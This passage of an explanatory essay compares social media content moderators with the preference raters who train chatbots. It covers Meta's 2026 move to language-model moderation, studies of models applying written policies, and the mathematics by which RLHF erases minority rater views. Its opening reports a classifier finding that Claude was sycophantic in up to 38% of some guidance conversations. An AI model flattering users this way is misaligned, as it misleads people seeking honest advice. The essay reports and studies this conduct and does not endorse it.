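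AI raters also measure how models behave after release. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes the written test, which included whether Claude maintained its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to the merit of an idea. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. To apply the test, the classifier had to judge how good the user's ideas were. The guidelines leave that question open, as they would for a human rater, so the AI rater has to fill some of the gaps.

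By late 2026 AI systems had taken over some rating but had not replaced people. Cox reported in September that OpenAI's projects could include more than 10,000 contractors, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also used human review. Raters at GlobalLogic feared that AI would replace them, according to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025). The team shrank, but this is weak evidence that AI replaced raters, because the company was also in a dispute with its workers. None of these reports gives the share of ratings that came from AI systems.

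Some contractors secretly used AI, so even a count of human raters would overstate how much human judgment developers were getting. One told Cox that it happened "all the time" and was the surest way to lose the job. Another admitted to it and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Two raters who paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot will probably agree, but their agreement will show little about the guidelines or what either rater thinks. Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI's projects, said that it pays experts for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it catches using AI to do a task.

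On OpenAI's projects, other contractors enforce the ban on AI use by reviewing the raters' work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable, and the reviewers may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously quick work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy also makes it hard for raters to answer a false accusation, for instance if they simply work fast.

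## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models in 2026

In 2026 Meta handed much of its moderators' work to large language models. The change can serve as a rough test of what the moderators contributed. A model given the same rulebook should moderate as well as they did if they only applied the rules, but worse if they also added judgment or local knowledge.

Comparing a model's performance with that of human reviewers would not settle whether the reviewers added anything to the written rules. A model may do worse because it misapplies a clear rule, or do as well because it fills gaps in the rules with information from its training.

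### From March to November

Meta wrote in 2025 that language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. On 19 March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them.

In that announcement, Meta (2026) promised to deploy the new systems over several years, and only once they consistently beat its existing methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They could adapt to local slang and code words, and worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

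The public Community Standards stayed the same, which makes it easier to compare the models with the moderators, but Meta did not say whether both would use the same internal rulebook. It wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps to apply it more consistently, a purpose similar to that of Dave Willner's orange-hat rule. Meta seems to have meant mainly the judgment of the experts who design and check the systems and make the most serious decisions.

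According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the Financial Times reported in June that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of that half to 2025. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% to staff, but the figure refers to review tasks. The Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to better quality.

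In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. According to Harrison Dupré's summary of their accounts, the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users then found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee called human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions".

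Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. It had been giving both figures since June.

### What counts as a mistake

Meta owns the policy, so it controls the answer key it uses to count mistakes. This works well enough when a model deletes a harmless holiday photo or misses an obvious scam, but reviewers get no credit for noticing something the key leaves out.

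Before Meta changed its reading of the rule, a reviewer who removed the cartoon about the rats of Knin because they recognised the insult to Serbs would have made a mistake, while a model that left it up because it missed the insult would have been right.

Suppose Meta counts 1,000 mistakes by its reviewers. In 200 of them, the reviewers went beyond the rulebook, for instance by removing a local insult that it doesn't cover. The other 800 are plain errors. A model that sticks to the text makes none of the 200 but makes 870 plain errors. Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes, although the model applied the written rules slightly worse than the reviewers did and left up the local insults. The figures would be the same if the reviewers had instead removed 200 pictures of women in bikinis that the rules allow, but few users would miss those removals.

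Mistakes can also fall overall while rising in smaller languages. Suppose 900 of the reviewers' 1,000 mistakes are in English and other major languages and 100 are in the rest. If the model cuts the 900 to 720 but raises the 100 to 150, the total again falls by 13%, while speakers of smaller languages face 50% more mistakes. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate.

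Meta's statement did not specify how many posts were tested, in which languages, or who decided the correct answers. According to heise online, some employees thought the company's performance metrics were insufficient, which Meta disputes. In March, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues had urged Meta, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and had offered to assess the systems independently. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

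The mistake figures Meta publishes are hard to use for this purpose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in that quarter at less than 0.1%. Both are shares of all content, most of which nobody would think of removing. About one removal in ten would be wrong if the true figures were just under those limits, but only one in fifty if they were 0.5% and 0.01%. Meta has also started using AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms, which is one of the statistics people use to judge moderation.

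### Layoffs at the same time

The employees' accounts describe a loss more directly, but Meta was cutting staff while it introduced the models. It laid off about 10% of its workforce in May 2026, according to TechSpot. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* puts the number laid off at 8,000, including some from the integrity teams that deal with harmful content.

Employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré reports that some had two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes cuts of half or two-thirds. One insider tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. If Meta removes a Turkish post by mistake and doesn't restore it, an employee who sees only the result can't easily tell whether the model misread the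 post or the person who used to correct such errors has left.

Employees who have lost colleagues, and may fear for their own jobs, also have reason to judge the replacement harshly, while Meta has reason to favor it because it stands to save a great deal of money.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. These counts don't show how many of the accounts had broken Meta's rules, or whether a model or a person made each decision.

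*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English online to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts for alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. But Meta said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are evidence against its earlier automation and show little about language models.

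The models' training further complicates the test. heise online reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. Suppose reviewers in Tunisia had for years treated a certain word as a slur, though no rule listed it. A model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same. Moderation of that word would then stay the same when the reviewers left, even though it had depended on their judgment and not on the rulebook. The loss might appear only later, when the slang had changed and there were no new human decisions to learn from.

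A cleaner test would give reviewers and a model the same new posts and the same rulebook, and keep the size of the team constant. People who knew the language could then judge the decisions without knowing who or what had made them. Without a test like this, it isn't possible to conclude from Meta's figures that its reviewers added nothing, or to tell from the employees' accounts how much the reviewers added.

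TikTok has gone in the same direction. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that the company announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Automated systems accounted for more than 97% of its 188 million video removals in the second quarter of 2026. That share is a poor measure of judgment, because it counts obvious pornography the same as a difficult case and excludes videos that moderators decided to leave up.

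### How a model applies a written policy

An older classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled posts, and its owner has to retrain it when the rule changes. A language model can instead take the written policy and a post as input and assess whether the post breaks the policy, much as AI raters compare chatbot answers under written guidelines. The policy team can then change a rule by editing the policy text.

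*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model built for content moderation. Willner also drafted Facebook's early rulebook. According to the paper, the vast majority of decisions on large platforms come from machine learning models, which are incapable of discretion, and front-line reviewers, who are "largely not allowed to use discretion". Policy teams write the rules as black-and-white codes that need as little personal judgment as possible. This is good evidence of what platforms intend, though not of what reviewers actually do.

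A model may also give the policy's text too little weight and remove whatever resembles the hate speech in its training data, just as a moderator may go by gut feeling. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving CoPE contradictory examples. Each example consisted of a policy, a post and the correct answer, and the same post appeared under several policies with different answers. One policy might forbid insults against a certain group while another left the group off its protected list. The model could not find the right answer from general ideas about offensiveness, so it had to use the policy. For each subject the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions, and for some subjects they also made small changes to the definitions in each.

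The method needs policies that have one right answer for each post. The researchers looked for ambiguous wording in four steps:

1. They wrote a policy and had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning.
2. A labelling system built on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same posts.
3. The researchers read only the posts on which the two versions had produced different answers, and decided which answer was more faithful to the text.
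4. They rewrote the unclear passages and repeated the process until the two sets of answers agreed closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags. A model gets a high F1 only if both are high.

CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech policies and posts it had not seen in training, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Its lowest score was 73%, on harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the harassment data were inconsistent or the subject is inherently harder. Facebook also had trouble with bullying.

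These scores show that a model can apply a clear text to a post quite accurately and do much of what Willner wanted moderators to do. They show much less about the rest of moderation. The researchers deliberately left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so the tests didn't cover questions such as whether the caption under a swastika was sarcastic. All the tests were in English. The researchers also decided the correct answers for their own data, so CoPE's scores have the same limitation as Meta's, except on two outside datasets.

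### Two models reading Bluesky's policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used a real platform's policy, including its ambiguities. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled each one themselves using the platform's categories, which include porn, threats, intolerance and rudeness. They gave various models a policy of about 3,000 words, which they divided into 177 rules. By their count, Meta's public policy is nearly nine times as long.

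The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, found 67% of the unsafe posts in a random sample, though 45% of the posts it flagged were safe. Bluesky's own system found only 12% of the unsafe posts but flagged no safe ones. Bluesky's system relies on software for most of its labels, and its moderators had probably never seen most of the posts it missed, so these results don't compare a model with a human reader.

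The models' decisions were closer to the researchers' when the models were given detailed rules. With only the names and short definitions of the categories, they flagged far more of the random posts than the researchers did. Adding details roughly halved the number of flags. Without those details, the models had apparently applied a stricter standard of safety, rather like Facebook's moderators in India when they had to remove anything that felt sexual.

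#### Which rules the models cited

Majumdar and colleagues then looked at how two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, justified their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Both had the complete policy, and they usually chose the same label. Gemma never cited 89 of the 177 rules and Qwen never cited 84. There were 71 rules, or 40%, that neither model cited.

This resembles the private lists of dos and don'ts that moderators in India made from their guidelines, but the models did not need to memorise anything. Many of the rules may not have applied to any of the posts, since half of the rules explain the principles behind the policy. The citations are also explanations that the models produced on request, and like the reasons people give, they may not reveal what led to a decision.

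The citations are more informative when the two models disagree, because they show which parts of the same policy each model gave weight to. The researchers ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.82 for posts the models labeled the same and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

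One Bluesky post crudely insulted both Christ and the reader. Gemma treated it as an attack on Christians and labelled it intolerance, while Qwen focused on the language and labelled the post rude. People have long disagreed about whether an insult to Christ is also an insult to Christians.

#### Asking people which model was right

Two of the researchers independently judged every disagreement. They could prefer either model's decision, accept both or reject both. Their kappa was only 0.27 on this choice and 0.25 on which decision the policy better supported. For the post about Christ, one accepted both labels and the other preferred Gemma's.

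The original labelling of all 4,000 posts had produced a kappa of 0.81, but that collection contained many easy posts, including 1,000 from verified organisations that were all safe. The second task contained only posts on which two models had disagreed. The panel also had only two people, and neither was a professional moderator.

When Gemma labelled a post as sexual and Qwen labelled it as porn, the researchers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases, probably because Qwen had misapplied a distinction that the policy draws fairly clearly. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers agreed with each other on the better decision in only 40% of cases, and a clearer reading of the policy would not have settled these disagreements.

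Some of this uncertainty may have come from missing instructions. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' working rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, a company whose software assigns the labels for sexual and graphic content. The models had no equivalent rules for rudeness, intolerance and threats, the labels that Bluesky's moderators assign. The moderators may have private guidance that would settle many of the disputes about rudeness, or they may use their own judgment.

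### Gaps that belong to the text

Gemma and Qwen gave different judgments of what was rude, even though the researchers had set them to give repeatable answers and neither model could be affected by fatigue or worry about pay. At least some of the disagreement among human moderators would therefore probably remain if they were all rested, well paid and perfectly obedient. People often attribute that disagreement to the moderators themselves, who may be tired, rushed, afraid of an auditor or used to different manners at home. The models' results support Sabrina Ahmad's complaint that critics blame Indian moderators for faults in the guidelines.

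The policy's text doesn't determine how a reader will fill the gap it leaves. The models had different training, which probably explains why one gave more weight to the definition and the other to the exceptions, much as two moderators with different backgrounds might. Replacing people with a model does not remove the need to fill such gaps. When one model reviews every post, the gaps are filled more consistently, and users may then mistake that model's tendencies for the platform's policy.

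Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a policy is complete. Models learn from much of the same internet text and may fill a gap in the same way, as Croatian reviewers apparently did when they all took the rule to cover only explicit comparisons. The rewording method that Chakrabarti and colleagues used is a better check, because it can expose a gap even with only one model. It could also quickly give a policy team answers about unclear passages, which moderators in Phoenix often waited for and did not get.

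Rewording the rules will not reveal one that is clear but wrong, such as Facebook's instruction to leave up posts supporting Ma Ba Tha, the extremist group in Myanmar. A model would probably have left the posts up however that instruction was worded, and its decisions would have matched Meta's answer key.

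## Where the comparison between moderators and raters holds and where it fails

Researchers and journalists have learned much more about moderators than about preference raters. Their findings apply to raters only where the two jobs are alike.

| Feature | Moderator | Preference rater | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The platform writes them | The developer writes them | Yes |
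| Gaps in the rules | The worker fills many | The worker probably fills more | Yes |
| Employer | Often an outsourcing firm | Often an outsourcing firm, sometimes the same one | Yes |
| Voice | Seldom enough to change a rule | Seldom enough to change a guideline | Mostly |
| Checking | Regular audits against an answer key | Hiring tests, second ratings, reviews | Partly |
| Task | Does this post break a rule? | Which answer is better? | No |
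| Person affected | A known user, who can often appeal | Nobody in particular | No |
| Reach | Usually one post | Answers to prompts the rater never saw | Mostly not |

### What carries over

Moderators and raters both follow rules that someone else writes, usually keeps confidential and often changes. Raters at GlobalLogic and moderators in Phoenix both complained that they could not keep up. Sama supplied workers for both industries, and one GlobalLogic rater found that her job had turned into moderation. Haste and fear of dismissal probably affect raters' choices much as they affect moderators'.

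Raters' guidelines probably leave larger gaps. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) tried to measure them. It calls the latitude a rater has in deciding which answer is better "alignment discretion", and distinguishes three situations. The principles agree if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, which leaves the rater no discretion. They conflict if they favour different answers, as when "be helpful" favours suggesting an aspirin and "refer to experts" favours suggesting a doctor. The rater then has to set priorities. The principles are silent if none favours either answer, and the rater has to decide without guidance from them.

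Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to two public datasets of people's choices between pairs of answers, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on collectively chosen rules for chatbots and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed, people had still chosen the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data.

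Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the raters had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had let the raters interpret "harmless" as they saw fit, so they broke no rule by going against the principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Guessing could produce the same result, since raters who guessed on 58% of the pairs and followed the principles on the rest would go against them 29% of the time. The figures are better evidence that the rules left raters a lot of discretion than that raters used it badly.

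When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, people usually sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and usually against "be helpful" and "protect free speech". This is unsurprising in a collection about avoiding harm, but people didn't favour any one principle every time. Unlike moderators, who can rely on a ranking of offences when rules overlap, these raters set their own priorities, which nobody had to write down.

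The two jobs differ more in how the work is checked. Moderators in Phoenix were audited every week, while OpenAI did much of its checking before it hired anyone. According to Coyne, the company tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A rater who has passed such a test may have less reason than Miguel had to guess what an auditor wants, and the developer may seldom need to overrule that rater.

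OpenAI's labellers could question researchers in a chat room, and Anthropic had a channel for discussing hard cases with its crowdworkers. Coyne points out that such discussions also dilute the workers' own judgment with the researchers'. At MegaTech's weekly meetings, moderators could object to a rule but also learned how the policy team wanted them to read it, so the meetings probably diluted their judgment too.

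### One post or two answers

A moderator can leave up two posts that disagree with each other, but a rater who has to choose between two answers must reject one, even if both are good. The rater's choice is therefore weaker evidence of what they find acceptable than a moderator's decision is.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice between answers by asking 20 Malaysians to mark each one as acceptable or not. The prompts were based on local online discussions, and each came with three answers from different models. Three people judged each prompt, and a majority accepted more than one answer on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%). For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence can have more than one acceptable answer because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but some people count from 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

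The participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, so the observed 79% doesn't show that people shared a view of which answers were good. However, if the developer had kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt, it would have discarded 214 answers, including 126 that most of their judges had accepted.

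Rating work that asks only whether an answer breaks a rule, as DeepMind's did, avoids this problem.

### Nobody to appeal

Users know when their posts disappear and may be able to appeal. One user's appeal led Facebook to find the missing exception for discussing Öcalan's imprisonment. When a rater rejects a chatbot's answer, there is no author to complain. Someone who later gets a bad answer from the finished model can object to it but cannot trace it to the ratings that encouraged it.

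Mistaken or unwanted ratings are therefore usually noticed only when someone analyses the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, such as the use of emojis. A language model describes each feature in words. The researchers then estimate how much the feature changes the chance that raters prefer an answer, after allowing for length.

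In one dataset of raters' choices between answers, those that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The raters were mostly on the political left or centre, and Movva and colleagues think they disliked these answers because sustainability had little to do with the questions. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, even in answers to someone who asks how to cut their household's emissions, without any rater having decided that it should.

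A moderator's decision also sometimes affects posts the moderator never reviewed, as the mistake about the Colombian police cartoon did. But Meta's matching software was designed to find copies of the same picture. A reward model has to score answers unlike any the raters saw, so it can extend a preference in ways they never considered.

### A 70–30 split in each job

Suppose 70% of moderators would remove a certain kind of post and 30% would leave it up. If software assigns each of 1,000 such posts to one moderator at random, about 700 come down and 300 stay up. The minority's view still determines what happens to some posts, so the decisions are inconsistent. Users can notice this, as ProPublica's readers did when Facebook treated similar attacks on Muslims differently.

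Now suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each answer a score, called its reward. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

To match a 70% preference, the gap between the two reward scores must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference would have produced a larger gap, so up to this point the reward model has preserved the split among raters.

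The split largely disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the chatbot to maximise:

average reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the penalty for moving. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put its usual range at 0.01 to 0.1.

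Take β = 0.1, and suppose the chatbot starts by giving A and B equally often. The best mix under this formula multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(gap/β):

odds of A to B = e^(0.847/0.1) = (0.7/0.3)^10 ≈ 4,780 to 1

The trained chatbot therefore gives answer A about 99.98% of the time, because the penalty is too weak to prevent it. Moving from an even mix to A every time raises the average reward by half the gap, or 0.42. The KL divergence for that move is ln 2, about 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07.

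The table compares this result with moderation, including the case where three moderators review each post independently and the majority decides.

| Size of the majority | One moderator per post | Majority of three moderators | Trained chatbot, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% |

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the split exactly and that training finds the best mix. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. A developer also rarely has hundreds of people judge one pair, so the 70% would usually come from many similar pairs with a few judgments each.

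The result also depends on the starting odds. If the chatbot at first gave A only once in 100 answers, training would raise A's share to about 98%. If it never gave A, no reward could make it start. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the starting model favours one answer so strongly that training discards minority opinions. The penalty thus preserves the starting model's tendencies, which may have little to do with what the minority of raters wanted. Removing the penalty would not help that minority either, because the best policy would then be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

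Whether losing the 30% is bad depends on why those raters chose B, which the formula does not take into account. If they misread the question, training has corrected their mistakes far better than a queue where one moderator decides each item would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's data and that researchers attribute much of this to noise. If the 30% had a settled preference for B, training has removed a reasonable answer.

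### Less independent, or more?

On one reading, this makes raters less independent than moderators. The former screener who broke the rules by quietly removing blackface videos changed what people could watch. A rater in a 30% minority can consistently choose B, and the chatbot will still almost always give A. The rater may not know they were in the minority.

The opposite reading is that raters, as a group, come closer than Facebook's moderators to setting precedents, although they give no reasons and do not know which of their choices will count. If the guidelines don't settle which of two responses is better, the raters' majority settles it for nearly every user, and nobody has to approve the decision. Buyl and colleagues contrast this with courts, where precedents develop through individual cases that other judges can review. As soon as the developer releases a model, it can repeat the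 raters' judgment across millions of conversations.

Whether a rater has more or less influence than a moderator depends on how closely the raters are divided. If 100 raters are evenly split between answers A and B and one switches to A, A's share of the chatbot's answers rises from 50% to about 60%. One moderator in 100 who changed their mind would alter only 1% of decisions, so the rater's influence in this case is about ten times the moderator's. But if the raters are already split 70–30, one rater switching sides makes almost no difference to the chatbot's answers.

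Even slight preferences might matter for this reason. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a small Llama model before and after the stage that includes preference training. When each version continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts, the word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before that stage and 51.4 times after it. The researchers then recruited people from countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, where English is widely spoken and AI companies often hire raters. Shown two versions of an abstract, these participants chose the one with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a model trained on a preference that small would produce the favoured version about 72% of the time.

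The preference may not be real, however. The researchers' regression, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, gives a plausible range of just under 50% to about 55%, where 50% would mean no preference. Participants also tended to reject the versions containing "nuanced", so their taste can hardly explain the use of that word. The Llama versions also differed in more than their preference training. The experiment makes it plausible that raters' slight tastes can spread through a model's writing, but does not show that they did.

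Buyl and colleagues found another reason to doubt the raters' collective influence. They ranked the 21 principles by how often people sided with each when principles conflicted, then did the same for models. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from people. The two language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44% of the pairs, no better than before the training. The reward models had learned much of the raters' priorities, but the language models apparently had not learned them from the reward models.

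In this test, the language models judged pairs of answers, whereas preference training mainly changes what they write. A chatbot might write the kind of answer raters liked and still choose differently from them when comparing two answers. So the result weakens the claim that raters' priorities carry over unchanged to the finished model, but it doesn't show that raters had no effect on its answers.

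### Training methods that keep the disagreement

Developers can change how much the chatbot's answers reflect the minority's view. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the chatbot near its starting behaviour and one that controls how varied its answers are. With the right setting, a 70–30 split among raters produces a 70–30 split in the chatbot's answers, apart from the influence of the starting model. In their experiments, a setting between this and ordinary training worked best, possibly because matching the split exactly reproduces raters' mistakes as well as their opinions.

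Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several. If 70% of raters prefer A, reward models carrying 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. The developer trains a separate version of the chatbot on each reward model, and can then use them in three ways:

- show the user several answers, or combine them into one;
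- pick the version that matches the user's stated preferences;
- choose a version at random, in proportion to its weight.

Choosing an answer at random brings back the inconsistency of moderation, since two users with the same question may get different answers. That does little harm if they asked for a story. But if they asked whether a medicine is safe, most people would want the company to decide the answer, as Facebook tried to do for threats. Showing users several answers avoids the random choice, but they then have to choose for themselves.

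The developer can use the method without knowing which rater made which choice. This protects raters' identities, but it also prevents the developer from recovering their actual views, because many different mixtures of opinion would produce the same percentages. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set of reward models can approximately match the percentages, and show that the developer can drop the most extreme models without losing much accuracy. A minority view may therefore still disappear if the developer treats it as an outlier.

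Another group of methods gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. A wide range can indicate that people disagree about the answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements people's choices with rough quality labels such as good, normal or bad. Existing datasets usually lack such labels, so it gets them from other models, which means that some of the information about how people disagree comes from software.

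Evidence that preserving raters' disagreements improves a chatbot is still limited. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. The raters differed on 85% of the answers. Models trained on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on the majority's ratings. But the answers had about three raters each, so keeping every rating probably also meant more training data. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented the minority's views.

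Movva and colleagues offer better evidence that raters have real differences to preserve. They estimate that 18% of the people in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most people strongly preferred lists. Adjusting a preference model to each person's taste in format made it slightly better at predicting that person's later choices. Noise would not have improved the predictions, so at least some raters' differences are stable. Developers can satisfy a taste for paragraphs fairly safely, but Movva and colleagues are more cautious about political views, because a chatbot that adapts to those may give people only answers that match what they already believe.

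### If the developer can filter everyone out

A sceptic could answer that raters are still not independent, because the developer chooses them, can discard their ratings and decides how much weight the rest get. Coyne describes jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater would judge a case and the developer chooses which groups sit on the simulated jury and in what proportions. This can give a minority more influence than its numbers would, but it also lets the developer change the verdict by changing the jury.

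Movva and colleagues show how effective such control can be. On Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, an answer that refused a request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. The voters were users rather than paid raters, but developers also train on their choices. Many voters had chosen toxic answers over proper refusals. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices, a reward model's score on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would have scored 25%. The researchers found no measurable loss in the model's other abilities.

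But the researchers had to find the preference before they could reverse it. On average, their features accounted for 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices. The rest presumably includes preferences that nobody has identified. A developer that trains a model on the data without such an analysis will also train in preferences it would have rejected.

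Filtering out raters can also have effects the developer doesn't intend. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who gave conflicting scores to similar material. One had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. In a collection of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters also tended to see more harm. The scale may partly explain this link, since someone who gives every prompt 100 will look perfectly consistent. Either way, a developer who removed these raters only to get rid of careless work would also have made the standard stricter.

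The sceptic is right that the developer has the final say. Coyne argues that raters can't have independent authority if a developer selects them for agreement and overrules them when they deviate. But being able to overrule people's decisions is not the same as making them. Meta could have overruled its Croatian reviewers on the Knin cartoon earlier, but did so only after the case had reached the Oversight Board. No similar process brings raters' choices to the people who wrote the guidelines, so a developer has to look for the ones it would want to change.
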